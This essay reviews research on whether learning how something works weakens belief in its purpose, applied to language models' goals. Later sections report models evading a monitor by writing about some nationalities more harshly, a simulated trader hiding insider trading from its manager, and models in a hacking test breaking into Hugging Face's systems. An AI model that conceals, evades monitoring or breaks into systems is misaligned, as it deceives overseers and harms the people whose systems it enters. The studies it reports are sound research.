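Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, found that learning how a cause produces its effect can make the cause seem weaker. They call this "the paradox of knowing more". In seven experiments, people saw data about how often two things occurred together. Some then learned that follow-up research had found a direct causal link between the two. Others learned that the cause worked through a mechanism that included a third variable. Both groups had seen identical data, so their estimates of the probability linking the two should have been the same, but in every experiment people gave a higher estimate when they believed the link was direct.

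Stephan and colleagues explain this as a confusion between discovering a mechanism and adding one. Suppose a plant extract brings down a fever in 80 percent of patients, and researchers then discover that it does so by blocking an enzyme. The extract still works for 80 percent of patients, because it was blocking the enzyme all along. If it has no other way of working, it might block the enzyme in about 89 percent of patients and bring down the fever in about 89 percent of those, which is about 80 percent overall. But someone who thinks of the enzyme as an added step may assume that each step works 80 percent of the time, which would make the extract work for only 64 percent of patients. People can feel that a longer chain is less reliable without doing this calculation.

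The confusion is understandable, because people do sometimes add steps to a causal chain. An engineer who puts a relay between a switch and a lamp, for example, adds a part that can fail. But a causal relation in nature doesn't change just because scientists learn more about it, and Stephan and colleagues argue that people lose sight of this.

The gene could have the same effect on beliefs about the narp. Someone who thinks that butterflies are responsible for the speckles may picture a direct connection. When she learns about XP2, she may see the gene as an extra step and conclude that butterflies are a less reliable source of speckles. This account and mistaken rivalry make different predictions about people who read that butterflies spread the gene and that the gene produces the speckles. Spelling out this chain should stop the gene from looking like a rival, but it also draws attention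 to the extra step, so the purpose might still seem weaker.

Even if people make this mistake about purposes, it may not change their beliefs much. The botanist who had never seen a narp gave speckles a probability of 0.9 if butterflies had favoured them, and 0.1 otherwise. If she mistook the gene for an additional step that works nine times in ten, the first figure would fall to 0.81. After seeing the speckles, she would then give the purpose a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.1), or about 0.89, instead of 0.90. The mistake would not account for a large drop in her belief, although she might still think "to attract butterflies" a noticeably worse explanation than before.

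There are other reasons to be careful about extending the result. Stephan and colleagues compared a mechanism with a direct link, which alone doesn't show whether the mechanism lowered people's estimates or the news of a direct link raised them. People may also have judged the link weaker because they had learned of another effect of the same cause. *Causal scope and causal strength* reports three experiments in which people tended to judge a causal link weaker when its cause could produce additional effects. Someone who learns about the enzyme knows of two effects of the extract, and may think it less able to bring down a fever for that reason alone.

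Learning more about a cause can also make it seem stronger. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) describe experiments by Barbara Koslowski in which people took the same correlation as evidence of a stronger cause when the link was plausible, such as one between longer hospital visiting hours and higher recovery rates. A mechanism might therefore make a link seem stronger if people had doubted it, but weaker if they had already accepted it. Most people probably find it plausible that speckles attract butterflies, so learning about the gene would remove little doubt.

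Beliefs about how strong a cause is may not be a good guide to how people rate explanations, either. In the experiments in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, half of the participants read about a possible mechanism connecting a cause to its effect. Mechanism information tended to affect ratings of explanations more than ratings of causal strength.

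### Enough explained

People look for explanations when something puzzles them. Once they know about the gene, the speckles may puzzle them less, and they may have less use for any other explanation. If so, they should lose interest in a second mechanism as much as in a purpose, and learning a purpose first should make them less interested in the mechanism. This account resembles Preston and Epley's idea that science and God compete as "ultimate explanations".

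One experiment by McCarthy and colleagues bears on this account. Adults read about the function and mechanism of an unfamiliar thing, some starting with the function and others with the mechanism. If learning the mechanism had satisfied them, those who read about it first should have paid less attention to the function and learned less about it. Both groups correctly answered an average of about 2.8 of the three questions about function.

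The order in which people read the explanations may have affected what they learned about the mechanism. Those who read about the function first got an average of about 1.97 mechanism questions right, compared with about 2.34 for those who read about the mechanism first. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), but if either explanation reduced people's interest in the other, it was the function that reduced interest in the mechanism.

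Scores on the function questions were close to the maximum, which could have hidden a small difference. Participants also had to page through both parts of the lesson, whereas in everyday life someone who is satisfied can stop asking. And a person can remember what a thing is for without thinking that this explains anything about it.

### Attention

A mechanism may also make a purpose seem less apt just by making people think about how things work, even if the mechanism belongs to something other than what they are explaining. That would explain why Lombrozo and Gwynne's mechanistic sample explanations made people cite functions less often for unrelated things, though people may just have been copying the samples.

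Zemla and Corral found that attention to mechanisms also changes how well people think they understand things. In their first experiment, 329 undergraduates saw pictures of 41 devices, such as a car, a stapler and a ballpoint pen, and rated how well they understood how each one works. Half of the students saw each device whole, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed.

The second experiment had 381 undergraduates and used no pictures. Before each rating, one group judged whether a statement about a mechanism was true or false, such as "scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound." Another group judged statements about functions, such as "people use alarm clocks to wake up on time," and a third group judged no statements. None of the statements mentioned the devices.

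| What students saw | Average rating of understanding, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Pictures of whole devices | 5.37 |
| Pictures of exposed parts | 4.22 |
| No statements | 5.11 |
| Statements about functions | 5.10 |
| Statements about mechanisms | 4.84 |

Zemla and Corral think people normally judge how well they understand a device partly by whether they know what it does and how to use it. Thinking about mechanisms makes them judge by whether they know how the parts produce the result, and they usually know less about that. If this is right, attention to mechanisms did displace attention to functions. Statements about functions made no difference, perhaps because the students were already thinking about functions.

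Zemla and Corral consider other interpretations. Students who saw the inside of a car may have noticed parts they didn't recognise and sensibly lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, the statements about mechanisms tended to be harder, so they may have reduced students' confidence in general, as a hard maths problem might. However, ratings tended to fall most for the same devices in both experiments (a correlation of 0.32), which is some evidence against a general loss of confidence.

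An earlier experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, which Zemla and Corral describe, did not find the effect. Whether people first explained why or how they do ordinary things, such as driving a car, made no difference to their initial ratings of how well they understood devices. Zemla and Corral suggest that explaining how to drive brings to mind a procedure rather than a car's inner workings.

Nobody in these experiments had to judge a purpose, and a student who sees the inside of a stapler presumably still knows what it is for. The results suggest that a mechanism can change which knowledge people consult, but not that it makes them endorse a purpose less. Thinking about mechanisms also made the students feel they understood less, which is some evidence against the idea that a mechanism leaves people feeling that enough has been explained. But the students didn't receive an explanation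 of any device, and one might have satisfied them.

### Telling the accounts apart

The evidence counts most strongly against the idea that people mistake mechanisms and purposes for rivals, and less strongly against the idea that they stop once enough has been explained. Attention to mechanisms probably affects which explanations come to mind. But people's reliance on shared mechanisms is almost uncorrelated with their reliance on shared functions, so one way of thinking is unlikely to generally prevent the other. The one-answer and added-step accounts remain plausible, but no study has directly tested either with a purpose and its mechanism.

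None of these experiments tested two of the accounts against each other. A researcher could distinguish most of the accounts by telling all participants that speckles attract butterflies, then giving each group different information about genes. One group would learn that the gene XP2 produces the speckles, another would also learn that butterflies caused XP2 to spread, and another would read about a gene in an unrelated animal. All participants would rate both how good an explanation attracting butterflies is and how likely it is to be the reason for the speckles.

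If the unrelated gene lowered the ratings as much as XP2 did, attention would best explain the drop. If XP2 lowered them only when people didn't know why it had spread, they had probably mistaken it for a rival explanation. If XP2 lowered them even when people knew why it had spread, it may have seemed like an added step, and these people should also say that butterflies are a less reliable source of speckles.

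The one-answer account and the enough-explained account would be harder to separate, because both predict that people will keep believing in the purpose but see less need to mention it. The researcher could compare the effect of only naming the gene with that of describing in detail how it makes pigment collect in spots. Either would answer the question, so the one-answer account predicts that the purpose will seem less apt by a similar amount. The enough-explained account predicts a larger drop after the detailed description, because it holds that people stop wanting explanations when they feel satisfied.

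## Does learning how an AI system computes change what people think it is for?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting one word after another. Companies build these models to answer questions and draft documents, among other things. Someone who learns about next-word prediction has learned a mechanism, like a reader who learns about the XP2 gene. If learning a mechanism weakens belief in a purpose, that person might become less willing to say that the model is for answering questions. But the question of purpose is more complicated for a language model than for a narp's speckles, because the model's makers have a purpose for it and people may think it also has goals of its own.

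### Use, goals and experience

A description of how an AI system computes could affect three judgments:

- what its makers use it for
- whether it pursues some end of its own, which is a goal attribution
- whether it has experiences, such as pleasure or boredom

Suppose a company sells a chess program to teach beginners. A player might say that it is for teaching, that its own goal is to win, and that it feels nothing when it loses. She could change her mind about any one of these beliefs without changing the other two. If she found out that the company really uses the program to collect data about its customers, she would still expect it to sacrifice its queen to win a game.

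Learning how the program searches through possible moves gives her no reason to doubt that it is for teaching, because the company had to give it some way of choosing moves to make it a useful opponent. But she might become less willing to say that the program is trying to win, whether or not that would be justified.

People can also attribute goals to a system without attributing experiences to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how psychologists often divide the capacities people see in other minds into agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as pain and pleasure. Someone can think that a navigation system plans routes without thinking that it feels anything.

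Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for an AI system that can pursue goals with some independence but gets those goals from people. When people attribute a goal to such a system, it is hard to tell what they mean. If a user asks the system to find a cheap flight, an observer who says it is "trying to find a cheap flight" may only be describing what the user wants.

### A five-minute lesson on next-word prediction

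It is hard to find an experiment in which people learn how an AI system computes and then say what it is for or what goals it has. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they recruited 470 US adults who knew little about AI and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos about language models, or none.

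Each video lasted less than five minutes and explained that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Beyond that, each took a different one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video took the physical stance and explained that a model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one of the most likely, so a sentence about going somewhere in summer might end with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video took the design stance and covered what people use language models for and how to get good results from them. The companion video took the intentional stance and compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend.

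Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues used a statistical method to group capacities whose ratings were correlated.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
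| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Only the companion video detectably changed these ratings. People who saw no video gave an average rating of 2.44 across all 40 capacities, while the machine and tool groups together averaged about 2.38, as calculated from the averages Chen and colleagues report. Learning about next-word prediction therefore did little or nothing to reduce the mental capacities people saw in language models, although the averages are uncertain enough that a drop of a fifth of a point could have gone unnoticed.

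In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, including having intentions. Again, people who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else, and there was no sign that the machine video's effect had changed.

People who watched the tool video heard what language models are for, but they didn't come to think that the models had more of a mind. The ratings had plenty of room to rise, and they did rise after the companion video. So people can learn a good deal about a system's uses without coming to see it as more of an agent with its own goals.

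Chen and colleagues' closest measure of goal attributions was "having intentions", but it may not capture such attributions well. The item fell into the emotional group, along with having free will and being self-aware, rather than with remembering things and doing computations. People may therefore have taken it as a question about whether a language model has a conscious mind. Someone who believes that a chess program is trying to win could still give it a 1 for having intentions. Chen and colleagues did not ask what language models are for, so their results don't show whether the machine video changed anyone's view of that.

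### Did the lesson have any effect?

People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). They were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), although the tool video increased this confidence as well. Explaining a mechanism may therefore affect people differently from merely reminding them of mechanisms, which made Zemla and Corral's students feel they understood less.

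The machine video also made people somewhat more careful with self-contradictory responses. In the August experiment, participants answered eight hard factual questions with the help of responses from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves. On those questions, participants overall gave the same answer as Theta about 62 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for those who had watched the machine video. Across all the questions, the videos did not detectably change how often people agreed with Theta.

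It is unclear how long any of these effects last, because everyone gave their ratings in the same session as the video. The second experiment took place nine months after the first but used new participants, so it doesn't show whether the effects lasted. Some people rated the models before they worked with Theta's responses and others afterwards. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who gave their ratings afterwards rated the models' cognitive capacities lower (5.41 against 5.83). Reading a few unreliable answers may have lowered people's opinion of a language model's abilities more than the lesson on mechanism did.

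### Why the lesson may not have changed people's view of the mind

The ratings had little room to fall. In the first experiment, people who hadn't seen the companion video rated the emotional capacities 1.62 on average, on a scale that starts at 1. If most of them already thought that language models have no intentions, a lesson on next-word prediction couldn't lower their ratings much.

Ratings of the cognitive capacities averaged 4.47, so they had room to fall. But a lesson on mechanism might raise some of them and lower others, and these changes would cancel out in the average. Someone who learns that a model calculates the probability of every word has good reason to rate it highly for doing computations but may rate it lower for reasoning.

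The wording of the lesson may also have limited any drop in ratings. The narrator described a mechanism called "attention", which helps a model use clues in the text, and asked viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer. He then compared their use of clues with the model's. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities that people rated afterwards. Viewers could have concluded that language models work more like people than they had thought.

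In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. He hypothesizes, without data, that people who describe human action as pattern completion may stop asking about reasons and intentions. This would be a case of a mechanism displacing a purpose, but in explanations of people rather than AI systems. Capraro himself doesn't think that a mechanistic explanation rules out responsibility.

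The same belief could lead people to keep attributing goals to machines. Someone who thinks she also talks by predicting words, and is sure she has goals, has no reason to think that predicting words rules out having goals. To find out whether viewers reason this way, researchers would need to ask them about people as well as language models.

Five minutes may be too short. Freire and colleagues describe a study of students who spent a week in workshops learning to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human-like. So even people who have programmed a system may not come to see it as more of a machine. But the students may have felt closer to Alexa because they enjoyed making things with it, and this closeness could have offset any effect of learning how it works.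 Perceived human-likeness, like the ratings of mental capacities, is at best an indirect sign of what goals people attribute to a system.

### What else a mechanistic description conveys

Even if the machine video had lowered people's ratings, it would be hard to tell whether the mechanism was responsible. The narrator said that language models "simply predict" the next word and ended by calling them computer programs. In the companion video, he called them "social and intelligent beings". Viewers could have based their ratings on these descriptions alone. The companion video also showed the language model as a robot, while the other two videos showed it as a box.

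Viewers may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Chen and colleagues told everyone who watched a video to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned from it. Someone who has heard that a language model is like a caring friend can work out which answer fits that message. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were probably not just repeating what they had heard. But they could have extended the message to capacities that the video never mentioned.

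Earlier research on robots has a similar problem. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) compared descriptions that presented a robot as having either a high or a low degree of mind. The descriptions affected how much mind people saw in the robot in virtual environments, but not in real-world ones. The low-mind description already states the conclusion that people would have to draw for themselves from a mechanistic description, so any effect it has is not evidence that learning a mechanism changes anyone's judgment.

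Training courses combine even more kinds of information. *The impact of persuasion literacy training* is about students who took online training on voice assistants' human-like features, how these features can persuade users, and what users can do about it. If students saw the assistants as less human after a course like this, they might have learned something about the technology, or that they weren't supposed to see it as human.

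A mechanistic text may also sound colder than an ordinary description. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording while keeping the content much the same. They gave 718 people in the United States several pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Some people read versions that described the systems in human terms, and others read versions that avoided such terms. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models think and make decisions, while the other referred instead to the mechanisms behind the models.

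Before and after reading, people answered questions about AI, including who is responsible when it causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it will replace workers. The wording of what they read had little or no effect on their answers. But when another 97 people read articles that warned of the dangers of AI, their answers changed substantially.

This is some evidence that cold wording alone doesn't change much, but Hou and colleagues did not ask whether AI systems have goals or experiences. In their closest question, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how much each was to blame. Someone who thought that a system pursued its own ends might blame it more. The wording made little difference to the rankings, even though some of the edits changed who was described as acting. For example, recommendation systems influenced what people buy in one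 version, while companies used the systems to do so in the other.

Studies of whether a chatbot's own wording makes it seem more human-like have had mixed results. Freire and colleagues report that people found a chatbot more human-like when it had a human name and used informal, conversational language. In another study, a system that called itself "I" instead of "the system" did not seem more human-like overall.

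A better test would use three texts of similar length and tone. One would explain how a language model predicts words, another how a data centre cools its computers, and the third would state that a language model is only a program, without explaining how it works. If the text about prediction had no more effect than the one about cooling, learning how the model works would not be responsible for the effect. If it had the same effect as the bare statement, people might have changed their minds because the text implied that the model is only a program, rather than because they learned how it works.

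The researchers would then need to ask participants separately what the makers use the model for, what the model itself is trying to achieve, and whether it feels anything. They could also ask again a week later. We might expect the answers about use to change least, because people usually know that companies build these models to be useful, and learning about next-word prediction gives them no reason to doubt it.

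### Judging a system by what it does

People may know how a system works and still judge it mainly by its behaviour. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and a circle. People described pursuit, conflict and fear, although they could see that the characters were only shapes. In the 1960s, users credited the chatbot ELIZA with understanding and empathy, though it produced its replies mostly by rearranging what they had typed. Freire and colleagues suggest that people who know a language model is a computational system may likewise still respond to it as if it had a mind.

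Judgments of experience also respond to behaviour. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most participants gave ChatGPT at least some probability of being conscious, and those who used it more often tended to give higher probabilities. Using ChatGPT may make it seem more conscious, or people who think it is conscious may use it more. The majority result is compatible with the low ratings for emotional capacities that Chen and colleagues found, because it would include someone who put the probability at only 5 percent.

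*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* describes another study, in which people saw a language model as more conscious when its text included reflections on its own thinking or expressions of emotion. A developer could add or remove such passages without changing much about how the model computes. People's judgments about whether a model has experiences can therefore change a great deal while their knowledge of its mechanism stays the same.

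The best evidence that people explain a machine's behaviour by goals comes from a study of self-driving cars. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. In one animation, the car slowed down before a corner where a building blocked the view, then stopped for two pedestrians. Half of the participants read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. The two groups were equally likely to mention mental states.

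Another 382 people then rated these explanations. They thought an explanation was better, and more useful for deciding when to trust the car, if it was more about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted their ratings better than anything else Gyevnar and colleagues measured. For a human driver, "to keep the pedestrians safe" would be a reason explanation, and people seem happy to accept the same kind of explanation for a machine.

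These ratings don't show that purposes displaced mechanisms, or the reverse. People rated explanations that cited purposes higher than counterfactual ones, such as that the car wouldn't have stopped if there had been no pedestrians. But they also liked explanations that cited what had influenced the car. For the animation with the pedestrians, one explanation that cited a purpose was rated 4.80 out of 5, and one that cited an influence was rated 4.78. The explanations of influences cited things outside the car, such as pedestrians and road markings, and nobody learned how the car's software chose between stopping and driving on.

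The wording of the task also encouraged people to think about goals. Gyevnar and colleagues told the people who wrote the explanations where the blue car was going, called this destination its goal, and asked why it had taken certain actions to reach that goal. Their results therefore can't show how readily people would have thought of a goal without prompting.

It is also unclear whose purpose people had in mind. Someone who says that the car stopped to keep the pedestrians safe could mean that its engineers designed it to protect people, or that the car itself was trying to. Both explanations cite a purpose, but only the second attributes a goal to the car. After learning how the software works, she might stop believing that the car had a goal but still believe that it was designed to protect people, and she could still explain the stop in the same words.

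## When does a network's mechanism count against the goal ascribed to it?

People may change their minds about an AI system's goals when they learn how it works, but whether they should is a separate question. A viewer who learns that a language model predicts the next word might be right to stop saying that it is trying to do anything, or she might be making the same mistake as someone who thinks the XP2 gene leaves nothing for the butterflies to explain. To tell which, we need to know how a network could come to have a purpose, and which facts about its workings would be surprising if it had the goal she ascribed to it.

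### How training could give a network's parts functions

A neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, computes by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, including adjustable ones called weights that determine what it does. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that this is a kind of selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce error tend to persist, as traits that help an organism reproduce do, so an arrangement's function is what it does to reduce error.

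Suppose part of a language model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which helps the model predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. If training built up that part because tracking the subject reduced prediction error, then the part is there because of what it does, which fits Wright's analysis of function.

Gradient descent differs from evolution in that it changes the weights in a direction that reduces the network's error, whereas mutations are random. On Wright's analysis this difference doesn't matter, since a designer doesn't try out features at random either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who explain the content of thoughts by functions usually allow that processes similar to natural selection can produce those functions.

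Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe an even closer parallel. In their example, a program chooses among several responses at random, and whenever a response succeeds, the program becomes more likely to choose it again. If we treat the chance of each response as the share of a population that behaves that way, and each success as extra offspring, the equations that describe the program's learning also describe natural selection.

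Developers usually train a language model in stages, so its functions can change. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that a model trained only to predict words may have functions that concern words alone, but that later training to make its answers match the facts could give it functions that concern the world.

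Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds for the children who played with it. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem not to have changed it since, so Grzankowski and colleagues say its only function is still to displace water. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. If so, "it only predicts the next word" is an incomplete description even of what training selected the model to do.

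### Why a function is not yet a goal

A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't want to. A whole system can also lack the goal that its history seems to suggest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare saying that a language model's goal is to reduce its error in training to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but the animals pursue food, safety and mates.

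A behaviour can also be triggered by things other than those it was selected to deal with. In an example from *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a frog snaps its tongue at little black flying things. Frogs kept this habit because such things have usually been flies. The snap's function is to catch food, but a frog might snap just as readily at a black pellet flicked past it. A network could likewise come to respond to something that always accompanied its target during training, rather than to the target itself.

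The selection argument therefore supports claims about what a network's parts are for, but it gives us only a first guess about what the network pursues. We can check that guess by looking at how the network computes or at what it does in new circumstances, and two well-known cases had opposite results.

### An algorithm that confirms a function

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did this kind of sum. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* recounts that the network placed the numbers around a circle and added them there. On a twelve-hour clock, nine is nine-twelfths of a turn and five is five-twelfths, which add up to one full turn and two-twelfths, or two o'clock.

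A point on a circle has a sine and a cosine, and for any two angles *a* and *b*:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

A network can therefore find the position of the sum by multiplying the sines and cosines of the two numbers.

The network started by memorising its training examples and only later moved to a general method, which adds numbers by rotating points around a circle. Both methods give the same answers to those examples, so correct answers to them couldn't show which one the network was using. Finding the circle method in the network was good evidence that it really added, because a network that only recalled answers would have been very unlikely to contain such a method. Rotating points around a circle is a way of adding, so it would be odd to object that the network only does that and doesn't add.

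Later work, also from 2023, revised the account of the mechanism but not of the function. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn a different algorithm for modular arithmetic, so two networks can add in different ways, just as two plants can get their speckles from different genes.

This variety makes it hard to read a network's purpose directly from its weights. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't directly encode goals. But their program saw only lists of weights, while Nanda and colleagues traced how a network transformed its inputs step by step. A network's workings may still contain evidence of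 its task even when the task is hard to recognise from the raw weights.

### An agent that passed by the cheese

The other case concerns an agent, a program that chooses actions, that learned to find cheese in simulated mazes. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that when they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often went to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

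In the training mazes, the claim that the agent's goal was to reach the cheese predicted its route well, and so did the claim that its goal was to reach the corner. Anyone who had watched only those mazes would have said the goal was to reach the cheese, but more mazes of the same kind would never have shown which claim was right.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a similar agent, trained in mazes with the cheese in or near that corner. It went to the cheese in some new mazes and to the corner in others. The researchers found parts of the network whose activity tracked the cheese's position, and by editing that activity they could partly steer the agent to other places. So the corner alone didn't explain the agent's behavior either, because the agent also responded to the cheese.

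Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the same two kinds of evidence for a language model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move one square at a time across a grid to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 percent of runs.

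A model that pursued only the goal square would have had no reason to favour the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the actual model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. As with the maze agent, the obvious goal explained only part of its behaviour.

Mistakes don't always count against a goal. Someone who walks the wrong way to the station may want to get there but have a bad map. To test whether a network's mistakes could be explained this way, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the network represented it. The reconstructions showed the walls only vaguely but placed the network and the goal square close to their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one.

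This only weakly favours the hypothesis that the model headed for the goal with a poor map. Where there are few walls, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some of the matches must be luck. The probe may also pick up information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues edited the model's activity, its choice of moves changed only if they edited every layer at once.

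Stronger evidence of this kind comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent the colour of a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used that activity to keep track of the game.

### Facts that fit every hypothesis

"It only multiplies matrices" (grids of numbers) is true of the network that adds, the agent that passed by the cheese, and a network with random weights that does nothing useful. We should expect a network to multiply matrices whatever goal we suspect it of having, so under the odds rule for purposes and mechanisms, this fact should not change our opinion about its goal.

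Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain why the first is good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not at explaining how to whisk an egg. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives a similar reply to the objection that patterns in a model's answers are only next-word prediction. The model produces every answer by prediction, so prediction doesn't explain why the answers vary with experimental conditions.

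Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that neural mechanisms produce our own utterances too, yet we have reasons for what we say. But the comparison doesn't show that language models have reasons. A mechanism would produce a model's output whether or not the model had reasons, so the existence of a mechanism supports neither sceptics nor enthusiasts.

If the agent's only goal were to reach the corner, we would be surprised to find that its network's internal activity tracks the position of the cheese. A specific finding like this can count as evidence for one goal and against another.

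A general fact about how a network works can sometimes count against an ascribed goal too, if it bears on a precise claim. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which one they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. The text so far completely determines the state of such a model, and the text before the answer was the same in every run. So no run could have contained a secret choice that the others lacked, and the different answers could not all have revealed a choice already made.

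Shkolnikov then put a secret choice in the models' input text, and they now gave about 99.9 percent of their answer probability to that choice. The models could stick to a secret choice if they had one, but the instruction to choose hadn't given them one. The fact that had ruled out a secret choice holds for all standard language models. It was useful because it made the observer's claim impossible, whereas matrix multiplication is compatible with any goal.

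### What outputs leave open

An observer often has only a system's outputs to go on. Smith and colleagues explain why this is a particular problem for language models. If we know what someone wants, we can usually infer what she believes from what she does, and vice versa. We know roughly what animals want, so we can work out some of their beliefs. With a language model, we are often unsure of both what it wants and what it believes. A change in the prompt can alter what it seems to believe, and it readily plays any part that a user describes.

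Different goals can produce the same behaviour, even in an animal. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely.

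Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in AI. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to evade the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, and the summaries would look the same in either case. They think that a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but that only further investigation could establish which it was.

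Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any investigation could fully settle what a system's goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Swapping the cheese for something else could separate two of these goals, but finer distinctions would always remain. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But this doesn't seem like enough reason to give up on specific questions. We can find out whether a voter wants lower taxes without ever knowing exactly what she has in mind. Similarly, researchers could discover that the corner influenced the maze agent without deciding exactly what counted as cheese.

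In a September 2026 paper, Shkolnikov raises a different difficulty, which is whether an objective belongs to the model at all. He adapted a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. He measured how much probability two models, Gemma and Qwen, gave to a concealing answer compared with a truthful one. Both favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip. For questions worded positively, such as whether inside information had reached the trader, the difference was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. For questions worded negatively, it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

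This is specific evidence of concealment, because there is no reason to expect mere inaccuracy to vary with what the manager knew. But it doesn't show where the tendency to conceal came from. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a reason to hide the tip and, in some runs, also told them to hide it. The instruction raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Without the instruction, the tendency could still have come from the models' training text.

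He concludes that the prompt, the training or the software around a model could account for every deceptive objective in the experiments he examined. As far as he knows, no experiment on deception shows that an objective belongs to the model itself. He takes the same view of an incident in July 2026, when AI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The test gave the models their objective, and the software around them kept them working on it. He considers the incident strong evidence of what the models could do and how hard they were to control, but not evidence that they had malicious aims of their own.

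Shkolnikov is right to be cautious about objectives that come from a prompt. An actor who plays a thief doesn't want to steal, and a model may stop pursuing an objective as soon as the prompt changes. His argument is less convincing for objectives that come from training. A voter's upbringing may have given her the wish for lower taxes, but the wish is still hers. Likewise, training might produce deceptive behaviour by giving a model a lasting objective, in which case the training and the objective would both explain the behaviour. Whether an objective persists across different prompts and situations is a better test than where it came from, and Shkolnikov also treats this persistence as a mark of a model with objectives of its own.

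### Is predictive success enough?

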